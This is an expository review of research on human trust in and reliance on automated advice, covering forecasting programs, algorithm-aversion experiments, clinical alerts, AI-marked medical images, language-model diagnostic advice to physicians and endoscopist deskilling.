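Suppose one autopilot in 10,000 has a serious flaw. A flawed one strays 1,000 feet from the selected altitude on half of its flights, and a sound one does so on one flight in a million. If a pilot sees such a deviation, the chance that the autopilot is flawed rises from 0.01 per cent to 98 per cent. Suppose also that the purchasing manager thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her forecasting program is flawed. A flawed program misses by more than 20 per cent in four months out of ten, and a sound one in one month out of ten. After one such miss, the chance of a flaw rises only to 17 per cent, and if the next month passes without one, it falls to 12 per cent.

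A pilot is therefore right to lose nearly all trust in an autopilot after one large deviation, but the manager would be wrong to react the same way to her program's miss.

### How many forecasts it takes to compare two advisers

The manager may not care whether the program has a flaw, as long as it makes smaller errors than the alternative. Suppose one adviser misses by 8 per cent on average and another by 10 per cent, and each adviser's errors vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of forecasts she needs from each:

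$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 8^2}{(10-8)^2} \approx 250$$

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. She would need nearly five years of weekly forecasts from each adviser, or about 21 years of monthly ones.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, that the two advisers' errors vary equally, and that neither adviser gets better or worse in the meantime. The last assumption is doubtful over five years, since the firm may well have replaced the program by then.

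The manager may need far fewer forecasts if both advisers predict the same cases. An unusual month tends to make both forecasts less accurate, and comparing them month by month removes much of that shared effect. If the sizes of their errors have a correlation of 0.8, about 50 forecasts from each adviser are enough. A firm that sells hundreds of products can also collect comparisons faster, although the comparisons are not independent if one storm reduces sales of all the products.

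She may also settle for a reasonable bet instead of a statistically significant result. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the worse adviser will come closer on any one forecast about 43 per cent of the time. The worse adviser will have the better average 29 per cent of the time after ten forecasts, and 10 per cent of the time after a year of weekly forecasts. One bad forecast is therefore almost no help in choosing between the advisers, but a year's record is a fair guide.

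A pilot can recognize a large altitude error by checking the altimeter, provided that the altimeter works. If the autopilot normally keeps within about 20 feet of the selected altitude, a deviation of 1,000 feet is about 50 times the usual maximum.

### The 70 per cent threshold

Daschner and Obermaier trace the threshold of about 70 per cent accuracy, below which a machine no longer seems nearly perfect, to automation research, including Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007). Other experiments suggest that the machine's exact accuracy matters less than whether it performs better than the person using it.

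Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, gave people an aid and told them it was right 70 per cent of the time. In one experiment, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal. In another, 32 students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. The researchers chose both easy and hard items. Across the experiments, the typical participant got about 95 per cent of the easier items right and 52 per cent of the harder ones, which is little better than guessing.

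Participants mostly ignored the aid on easier items and relied on it for harder ones, which was the best way to use it. If half the items are easy, someone who always ignores the aid gets about 74 per cent right, someone who always follows it gets 70 per cent, and someone who uses it only for the hard items gets about 83 per cent. Since the aid's accuracy was the same throughout, a fixed threshold can't explain why people used it for some items and not others.

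People do not always judge their own accuracy well. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1986) in which participants looked at three of a student's grades and judged whether the student had won honours. A simple rule, answering yes if at least two grades were As, was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers warned some participants that most people could not beat the rule and that those who tried did much worse. Most participants departed from it anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it. They departed from it more when they received feedback on their answers.

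The two experiments differ in what people could learn about their own accuracy. Someone who gets 95 per cent of the easy dot displays right will soon notice. In the experiment with grades, feedback showed participants that the rule failed three times in ten, and they could easily imagine that they would have spotted the exceptions.

### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon a good forecasting model after seeing it err. They give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives at work 20 minutes late. They suggest that most people would forgive themselves for this, but many would be reluctant to use a GPS again if it had recommended the detour.

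In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers for a business school. They used real application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how past students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. One group made 15 predictions and saw the model's prediction and the true result after each. A second group saw only their own predictions and the results, a third saw only the model's predictions and the results, and a fourth skipped this stage.

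Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They had to use the same source for all ten, and they earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The other studies followed a similar plan. Two took place in the laboratory, with 206 and 354 participants, and two took place online, with 410 and 1,036 participants who estimated the rank of US states. The model outperformed the human forecasters in every study, but participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. In the study with 354 participants, the human alternative was a stranger, so confidence in one's own judgement can't fully explain the result.

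Participants who saw only the model's errors may have had an excuse for rejecting it, because they had not seen how large their own errors would be. That excuse does not apply to participants who saw the model outperform the human. Fifteen predictions may be too few to establish which forecaster is better, but weak evidence in the model's favour is not a reason to turn away from it.

Participants could not blend the two predictions, so a small loss of confidence may have been enough for many of them to switch to the human forecaster, as with the ten managers in the earlier example. Switching can still make forecasts less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. An advantage of that size adds up over thousands of cases but is hard to see in 15.

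In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) measured how much people used advice on a forecasting task. They found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, participants reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice, as the schema predicts.

The participants also felt they had much more in common with the human advisers, although they had no relationship with them. This could explain the result even if the participants didn't believe machines were perfect. Someone who thinks "I might have said that too" has a reason to forgive a person but not a program. In his later dissertation, which includes this experiment, Prahl found that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, especially when the automated adviser had replaced a human.

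### Equal advice from an algorithm and a colleague

Daschner and Obermaier studied how bad a forecast has to be before people lose trust in its source. They showed 389 participants at a German university a bar chart of 14 weeks of demand for a product. Participants forecast the next week's demand, saw advice, and could then revise their forecast. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a colleague, whom the researchers deliberately did not describe as an expert. Both groups saw the same numbers.

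The advice missed by 5.41, 10.70 or 15.10 per cent, depending on the group. Participants' own first forecasts missed by about 11 per cent on average, so the advice was better, about as good, or worse. After the first round, each participant saw the percentage errors of their first forecast, their revised forecast and the advice. They then forecast demand in a second country with help from the same adviser. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice before and after this feedback.

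| Error in the advice | Colleague, before | Colleague, after | Algorithm, before | Algorithm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.41 per cent | 0.296 | 0.392 | 0.383 | 0.416 |
| 10.70 per cent | 0.440 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
| 15.10 per cent | 0.422 | 0.277 | 0.452 | 0.278 |

When the advice was better than participants' own forecasts, the weight they gave it did not change reliably for either the colleague or the algorithm. When it was worse, the weight fell by a similar amount for both. When it was about as good as their own forecasts, participants gave the colleague much less weight than before but gave the algorithm about the same, which is the opposite of what the schema predicts.

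Participants did expect the algorithm to be more accurate, so the first step in the schema held up. Among those whose expectations the researchers report, the average expected error was 8.46 per cent for the algorithm and 10.91 per cent for the colleague. An error of 10.70 per cent was therefore slightly better than they expected from the colleague and worse than they expected from the algorithm. Yet the weight participants gave the colleague fell, even though the colleague had met expectations, while their greater disappointment with the algorithm did not lead them to rely on it less.

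Participants lost about the same amount of trust in both advisers, but reduced their reliance only on the colleague. On a seven-point scale, beliefs about the adviser's competence, benevolence and integrity fell from 4.85 to 3.35 for the colleague and from 5.09 to 3.65 for the algorithm. Daschner and Obermaier suggest that participants continued to use the algorithm because they still had more faith in its integrity, meaning its error-free analysis of the data. Someone with that belief could regard the 10.70 per cent miss as bad luck. If so, people who think machines are consistent would not blame them for an unlucky forecast, although in the schema the same belief makes mach
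errors more damaging.

This explanation is interesting, but the result it explains is fairly fragile. The overall test of whether the change in weight depended on the combination of adviser and accuracy was not significant (p = 0.107), and the difference between the two advisers' changes at 10.70 per cent was only borderline (p = 0.050). Before anyone had received feedback on the adviser, the average weight that different groups gave the colleague's advice already ranged from 0.296 to 0.440. That range is nearly as large as the drop being explained, though some of it may come from differences in the advice itself.

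Daschner and Obermaier conclude that people's own accuracy is the likely threshold between good and bad advice. However, they tested only three levels of accuracy, so the threshold for trust could lie anywhere between 5.41 and 10.70 per cent. Their conclusion fits Liang and colleagues' results, in which people used an aid when it was better than they were. It also makes it more striking how little weight participants gave to good advice. By the formula for the best weight, advice with half the participant's own error should get a weight of about 0.8 if the errors are independent. Participants gave it only about 0.4, even after seeing how accurate it was.

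### When the cause of an error is visible

Whether an error in a snowfall forecast matters in practice depends on the decision someone has to make. In Short's experiments, a school should close if at least six inches of snow fall. If the program predicts four inches and six fall, the school stays open when it should have closed. If the program predicts three inches and five fall, the error is also two inches, but keeping the school open is still correct. Short counts only errors that would lead to the wrong decision, so a program that is 70 per cent reliable would lead to the right decision in seven cases out of ten.

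Each participant used two fictional forecasting services for ten trials each. One service gave only its forecast, and the other also showed raw data on temperature, humidity, air pressure and the direction of the storm. In the experiment on noisy weather, the raw data always matched the forecast, so participants had no way to foresee an error. In the experiment on miscalculation, the data matched the snow that fell, so a careful participant could notice that the service had miscalculated.

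If people forgive bad luck more readily than a fault, they should have trusted and relied on the miscalculating program less than the program in the noisy experiment. Final trust was lower in the miscalculation experiment (p = 0.04), but reliance did not differ significantly between the experiments (p = 0.33). At 70 per cent reliability, the supposed threshold for abandoning the program, participants still followed it in about 85 per cent of trials in the noisy experiment and 82 per cent in the miscalculation experiment, so if anything they relied on it too much.

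This is a weak test of whether people distinguish faults from bad luck. The services without raw data looked the same in both experiments, so participants could not tell why those services made errors. Some participants also found the raw data confusing. In the miscalculation experiment, showing the data raised final trust in the service and made people follow its forecasts less, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. Apparently, they liked being able to check the service but often disagreed with it when they should have followed it.

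Participants allowed for uncertainty better before an error. They followed forecasts much less when the prediction was close to six inches, where a small miss could change the decision. Afterwards, those with a 90 per cent reliable program remembered it as wrong 16 to 18 per cent of the time on average, while those with a 70 per cent reliable program remembered its error rate about correctly. A good program's errors may stand out in memory, as the schema would suggest, but people guessing a rate as low as 10 per cent also have more room to guess too high than too low.

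In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher could easily work out the right mark. The right mark was 8 for half of the teachers, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for the other half, which made it too lenient. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI system.

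When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it came from the AI than if it came from a colleague. Their own marks were on average 1.59 points away from the right one with the AI's proposal and 1.39 with a colleague's. That difference is about 14 per cent, or 22 per cent in Goulas and colleagues' main estimate, which uses a regression to adjust for differences between teachers. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its source made no reliable difference.

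Each teacher marked only one exercise, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's error reduced trust in its next mark. But it does show that people may fail to act on a plainly visible error, and they have to notice an error before it can reduce their trust in a machine. The AI's marks fared as well as the colleague's or better, whereas they should have fared worse if the teachers had expected the AI to be perfect and treated any lapse as proof of a flaw.

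Goulas and colleagues argue that harshness made the AI seem more competent. Their data fit this poorly. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

### Why the experiments disagree

The forecasting experiments disagree on whether an error reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a person, so they don't support a general rule. Dietvorst and colleagues found that it did, as did Prahl and Van Swol, but Daschner and Obermaier found either no difference or the reverse. The first two results also come from forecasting, so the disagreement doesn't show that the schema applies only to detection aids.

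The pattern of errors may help explain the disagreement. Daschner and Obermaier suggest that Prahl and Van Swol's participants may have reacted more to a sudden lapse in an otherwise consistent adviser than to the size of the error. Their own participants saw only one result before deciding how much to rely on the adviser again, so no run of good advice came before it. On this view, people may simply expect a machine to keep performing as it has so far, even if they don't think machines are perfect. That is reasonable for an autopilot but not for a demand forecast.

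That explanation fits Dietvorst and colleagues' participants less well, because they saw the model make ordinary errors throughout the 15 predictions. The form of the decision may matter more here, since they had to choose one forecaster, whereas Daschner and Obermaier's participants could move partway towards the advice.

There is more consistent evidence that people judge a machine against their own performance, at least when they know how good they are. A student working with easy and hard dot displays can gauge their own performance in one session. The purchasing manager may need years of forecasts to learn whether the program is better than she is, and until then she can think, each time it misses, that she would have done better.

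A better test of the schema in forecasting would show participants the same sequence of errors from either a machine or a person, vary whether a bad error followed a good run, and tell some participants which errors no method could have avoided. If those participants still judged the machine more harshly for the unavoidable errors, the cause would have to be something other than mistaking bad luck for a fault.

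## Diagnosis support: what doctors do with a machine's opinion

A doctor who ignores a program's diagnosis may never learn which of them was right, since the patient may recover anyway or go to another hospital, whereas a purchasing manager can eventually check a forecast she ignored against the month's sales. Researchers therefore often study doctors' choices using old cases whose correct diagnoses are already known. They also use records of what doctors did in ordinary practice.

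Diagnosis support takes three main forms. An *alert* interrupts the doctor. When she prescribes ibuprofen, for example, a pop-up window warns her that this patient's body clears the drug slowly. A *mark* appears on an image, such as a box around a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. A *proposed diagnosis* answers the doctor's own question, perhaps with a probability of pneumonia or a list of likely diseases.

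An alert is much like a reactor alarm, since the doctor may or may not comply with it and may also rely on its silence. A proposed diagnosis is more like the kettle forecast, because the doctor usually has her own opinion and must decide how far to move from it. A mark on an image resembles both, because the doctor judges for herself what is inside the marked box but may look less carefully at unmarked areas.

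### One scan from first reading to report

Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, is looking for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. She sees no clot, but the software then flags one. She looks again and has to decide whether the grey patch in the flagged artery is a clot or a blur from the patient's breathing. If she reports a clot, the patient will probably start taking blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. If she doesn't, the patient may go home with a dangerous clot.

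If the software had flagged nothing, she would have had no reason to look again, even if both of them had missed a clot. Once she has made a first reading, the software can correct it only where the two conflict. Suppose she and the software read 100 scans with these results:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her first reading right | 85 | 5 |
| Her first reading wrong | 7 | 3 |

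The doctor is right about 90 scans on her own, and the software is right about 92. They disagree on 12. If she always keeps her own reading, she stays at 90, and if she always defers to the software, she reaches 92. If she deferred in a random half of the disagreements, she would get about 91 right. To reach 97, she would have to tell the seven disagreements in which the software is right from the five in which it is wrong. Accurate software therefore doesn't guarantee that a doctor who uses it will become much more accurate.

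Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied how radiologists responded to software that flags clots on scans, in a hospital system that introduced it in stages. The study covered over 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with the software 84 per cent of the time when it flagged a clot and 97 per cent of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30 per cent of the flagged clots at first and 12 per cent by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

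The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the software was, or that they had less time to question its results, because the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patients' death rate did not change, which is reassuring, but many wrong reports would do harm without killing anyone. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a radiologist who agrees with a flag may have changed her mind or may have already seen the clot, and the 97 per cent includes any clots that both she and the software missed.

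### Overriding an alert

Doctors override a large share of the alerts they receive about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which the override rate ranged from 49 to 96 per cent across health systems, with a median of 87 per cent. This resembles how people respond to an alarm with many false positives, but the override rate doesn't show how many of the overrides were mistakes.

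More recent records of individual alerts show lower override rates and suggest why doctors override alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients with a gene variant that makes the body clear these drugs more slowly. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. The rate was 4 per cent in emergency medicine, 52 per cent in family and internal medicine, and 57 per cent in rheumatology.

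Doctors overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had previously received such a drug, but about 4 per cent of those for other patients. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism (30 per cent) than for those with intermediate metabolism (39 per cent). Both differences suggest many doctors read the warning and weighed it against what they knew about the patient. They could still have been wrong, since a patient who has tolerated a drug so far may come to harm later.

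Doctors may also override an alert to postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, or 60 per cent. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Following up is sensible because a single high reading may come from a nervous patient, but the doctor may forget to do it once the alert has closed.

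Doctors are right to override other alerts because the alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's medicines that appeared when a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it. The reminder also appeared by mistake to doctors outside the hospital who looked at the patient's record.

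False alerts can make doctors dismiss true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become a habit, so that a doctor closes the alert without taking in the warning. This is a monitoring failure, like ignoring a reactor alarm. A doctor who reads the warning and wrongly rejects it has instead made an error of judgement, but the override rate includes both cases.

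Removing useless alerts is an obvious remedy. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a medical centre whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and reduced the number of alerts by 75 per cent. If it removed only insignificant alerts, the share worth reading would have risen from 8 to 32 per cent. However, as *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* points out, doctors disagree about which alerts are safe to remove. Software can predict with more than 90 per cent accuracy which alerts doctors will override, but suppressing those alerts would be safe only if doctors were right to override them.

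A doctor can learn little about an alert's accuracy from her own patients, as sepsis alerts show. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone outside the company tested it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were true. By the same calculation as for reactor alarms, the chance of sepsis rose from about 7 to 12 per cent with an alert and fell to about 5 per cent without one. A doctor who gave the model little weight would have been roughly right, but she could hardly have known this from her own work, because she saw one alert at a time and did not see most of the cases the model missed.

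### Marks on an image

Marks on an image work well when a doctor can check them at a glance. During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while withdrawing the camera. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations that find at least one. Sánchez reports two randomised trials of software that draws a box around possible polyps. The rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one trial, with 685 patients, and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in the other, with 1,058 patients.

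The benefit depends on how much the endoscopist would have missed, because a box around a polyp they have already noticed adds nothing. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, another randomised trial, found no improvement in adenoma detection among highly experienced endoscopists, who were already detecting more than the researchers had expected.

The lack of a mark can also mislead a doctor. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms, with and without marks from an AI system. For the cancers the system had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the system and 39 per cent with it. The extra misses are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made when their aid gave no alert. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so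 the study is weak evidence of how often this happens in screening.

A reader can make an omission error with an image in two ways. She may never look properly at the unmarked area, which is a failure of monitoring. Or she may see a doubtful shadow and decide it must be harmless because the computer didn't mark it, which gives the missing mark too much weight as evidence. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes research in which mammogram readers made the second kind of error with ambiguous images. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two by recording whether readers looked at the area. In the British study, the readers' gaze changed only when the computer's marks were wrong, so the wrong marks seem to have affected where they looked as well as what they concluded.

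### Following a wrong suggestion

Concern about automation bias in medicine is older than current AI. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the early research in *Automation bias* (2012). According to Romeo and Conti's summary in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), experience and confidence in one's own decision reduced reliance on a system, although experienced users were still susceptible. Complex tasks, heavy workload and time pressure increased reliance, and a general readiness to trust seemed to matter most.

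The size of the effect varies a good deal between tasks. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* mentions a study of a diagnostic program in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for the program's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. *Black Box Warning* reports a higher figure for software that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, this led to unnecessary treatment with blood thinners or heart rhythm drugs.

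In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), which Sánchez describes in detail, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

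| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Over all 40 images, the figures work out to about 62 per cent correct for the inexperienced radiologists and about 71 per cent for the very experienced. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every one. They rejected some of the right suggestions and followed most of the wrong ones.

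The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no condition without suggestions. The fall in accuracy therefore overstates the harm, because some radiologists would have misjudged these images unaided. The system was also wrong far more often than software in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

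The radiologists seem to have made these errors more by weighing the advice poorly than by monitoring the system poorly. They had the image in front of them and had to rate it, and many apparently let the suggestion decide a doubtful case. Very experienced radiologists have firmer opinions to weigh against it. Wrong advice may have a similar effect even when it doesn't come from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

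### Combining a probability with a reading

Radiologists can also give a machine's predictions too little weight. *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) studied how professional radiologists combined their own information with predictions from an AI system. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026).

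Probabilities need a different rule from forecasts of kettle sales. Suppose 10 per cent of the patients sent for a certain X-ray have pneumonia. From her own reading, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20 per cent, and the software puts it at 60 per cent. The estimates combine through their odds:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{her odds} \times \left(\frac{\text{software's odds}}{\text{odds before anyone looked}}\right)^{w}$$

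Here $w$ is the weight she gives to the software's evidence. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The software's odds are 1.5, and the odds before anyone looked were 0.11, so the fraction is 13.5. If she and the software used entirely separate evidence, $w$ should be 1. The final odds are then about 3.4, a 77 per cent chance of pneumonia. This is higher than either estimate because each is a separate reason to think this patient is more likely than average to have pneumonia, so a radiologist who settled between 20 and 60 per cent would underestimate the chance.

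But her estimate and the software's usually rest on some of the same evidence. If both reflect the same shadow, she should count it only once. If the software's estimate already took account of everything she saw, the right answer would be its 60 per cent, which corresponds to a $w$ of about 0.7. A $w$ of 0.5 would give 48 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes when using a machine's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information, which is called *automation neglect*, and they failed to allow for the overlap between the predictions and that information. The first mistake makes radiologists adjust their judgements too little and the second makes them adjust too much, but the errors don't necessarily cancel out for any particular patient. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, which studies how people change their beliefs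 after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect in its data.

A single habit could explain why radiologists neglect AI in one experiment and follow it into error in another. Suppose a radiologist always moves her estimate 40 per cent of the way towards the software's. She moves too little when the software is right, losing much of the benefit, but far enough when it is wrong to turn some correct readings into mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues' results for wrong suggestions show only the second effect. Telling her to trust the software more or less would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. She needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong, which is what Lee and See call resolution.

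### Advice from a language model

Language models can supply a diagnosis for almost any case, along with reasons. In an early randomised trial, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The result drew attention because access to an accurate model had hardly improved the physicians' scores, but that model is now several generations old. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that training physicians to use AI may increase the benefit.

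Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 2025 trial in Pakistan included 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

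The physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who received some wrong ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases for the physicians who received some wrong recommendations, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

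In the trial, training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect physicians from its errors. The time limit may have contributed, since twelve and a half minutes per case leaves little time to work out a diagnosis and then check the model's. Because every participant had received the training and worked with the model, the trial doesn't show whether the training helped, or whether physicians with a partly wrong adviser do worse than physicians with none.

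*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested a way to reduce physicians' over-reliance on a model's advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

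The benchmark figure could help physicians decide how much to trust the model in general, while the traffic light could help them tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The trial tested them together, so it can't show which one worked. The light may also have been more reliable in the trial than it would be in practice. It averaged the judgements of three other language models, which may readily spot an error planted by a researcher but be much worse at spotting one that ChatGPT made by itself, especially if they tend to make the same error. A green light on a wrong diagnosis would then give the physician another reason to accept it.

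Less experienced doctors seem to gain the most from a model's advice, but they may also be less able to reject it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses clearly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. The benefit shrank markedly when the model's output was biased.

These results mostly concern how physicians weigh evidence, but how easily they can check the advice matters too. An endoscopist can check a marked area by looking at the tissue inside it, while a physician checking a proposed diagnosis must do much of the reasoning needed to reach one herself. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has improved detection on images more reliably than open-ended diagnosis. The explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly. A physician who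 skips the check because it takes too long has made the same choice as a busy operator who doesn't verify an aid's diagnosis, even if it looks like misplaced confidence in the advice.

The timing of the advice may make this worse. Physicians in the *Copilot* study heard suggestions from a voice-based system while still questioning a simulated patient, and they showed signs of overreliance. A suggestion that arrives so early can influence which questions a physician asks, so she may never form an independent opinion to compare with it.

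### Finding polyps without the software

Bainbridge's warning that automation weakens the skills people need when it fails may also apply to doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

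In examinations done without the software, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795) to 22.4 per cent (of 648). The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, and the records lacked a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. Busier endoscopists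 may also have hurried. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The results with the software on are also hard to explain by a loss of skill alone. In the second period, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with endoscopists whose unaided performance it had already weakened. A simpler explanation is that there were fewer adenomas to find in the second period, which would lower detection rates both with and without the software. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also warns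 against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A more recent study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

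| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Six experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they used it. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed reliably from its starting point. The study was prospective, but it also lacked a comparison group that never used the software. The inexperienced endoscopists had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The endoscopists also estimated polyp size by eye.

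Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any effect may therefore be temporary. If so, it would be closer to complacency than to the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described. An endoscopist who expects a box around each polyp may search the bowel wall less actively on a day without boxes, even though she can recognise a polyp as well as ever. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, so they could not check whether examinations had become quicker.

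## Letting the system decide: when a judgmental system replaces the human judgement

The doctors and managers described so far all made the final decision themselves, however much they relied on a machine's advice. A firm could instead send its program's forecast of 1,200 kettles straight to the supplier as an order. The purchasing manager would then no longer choose how much weight to give each forecast, because the firm would already have decided to give it a weight of 1 for every product and every month.

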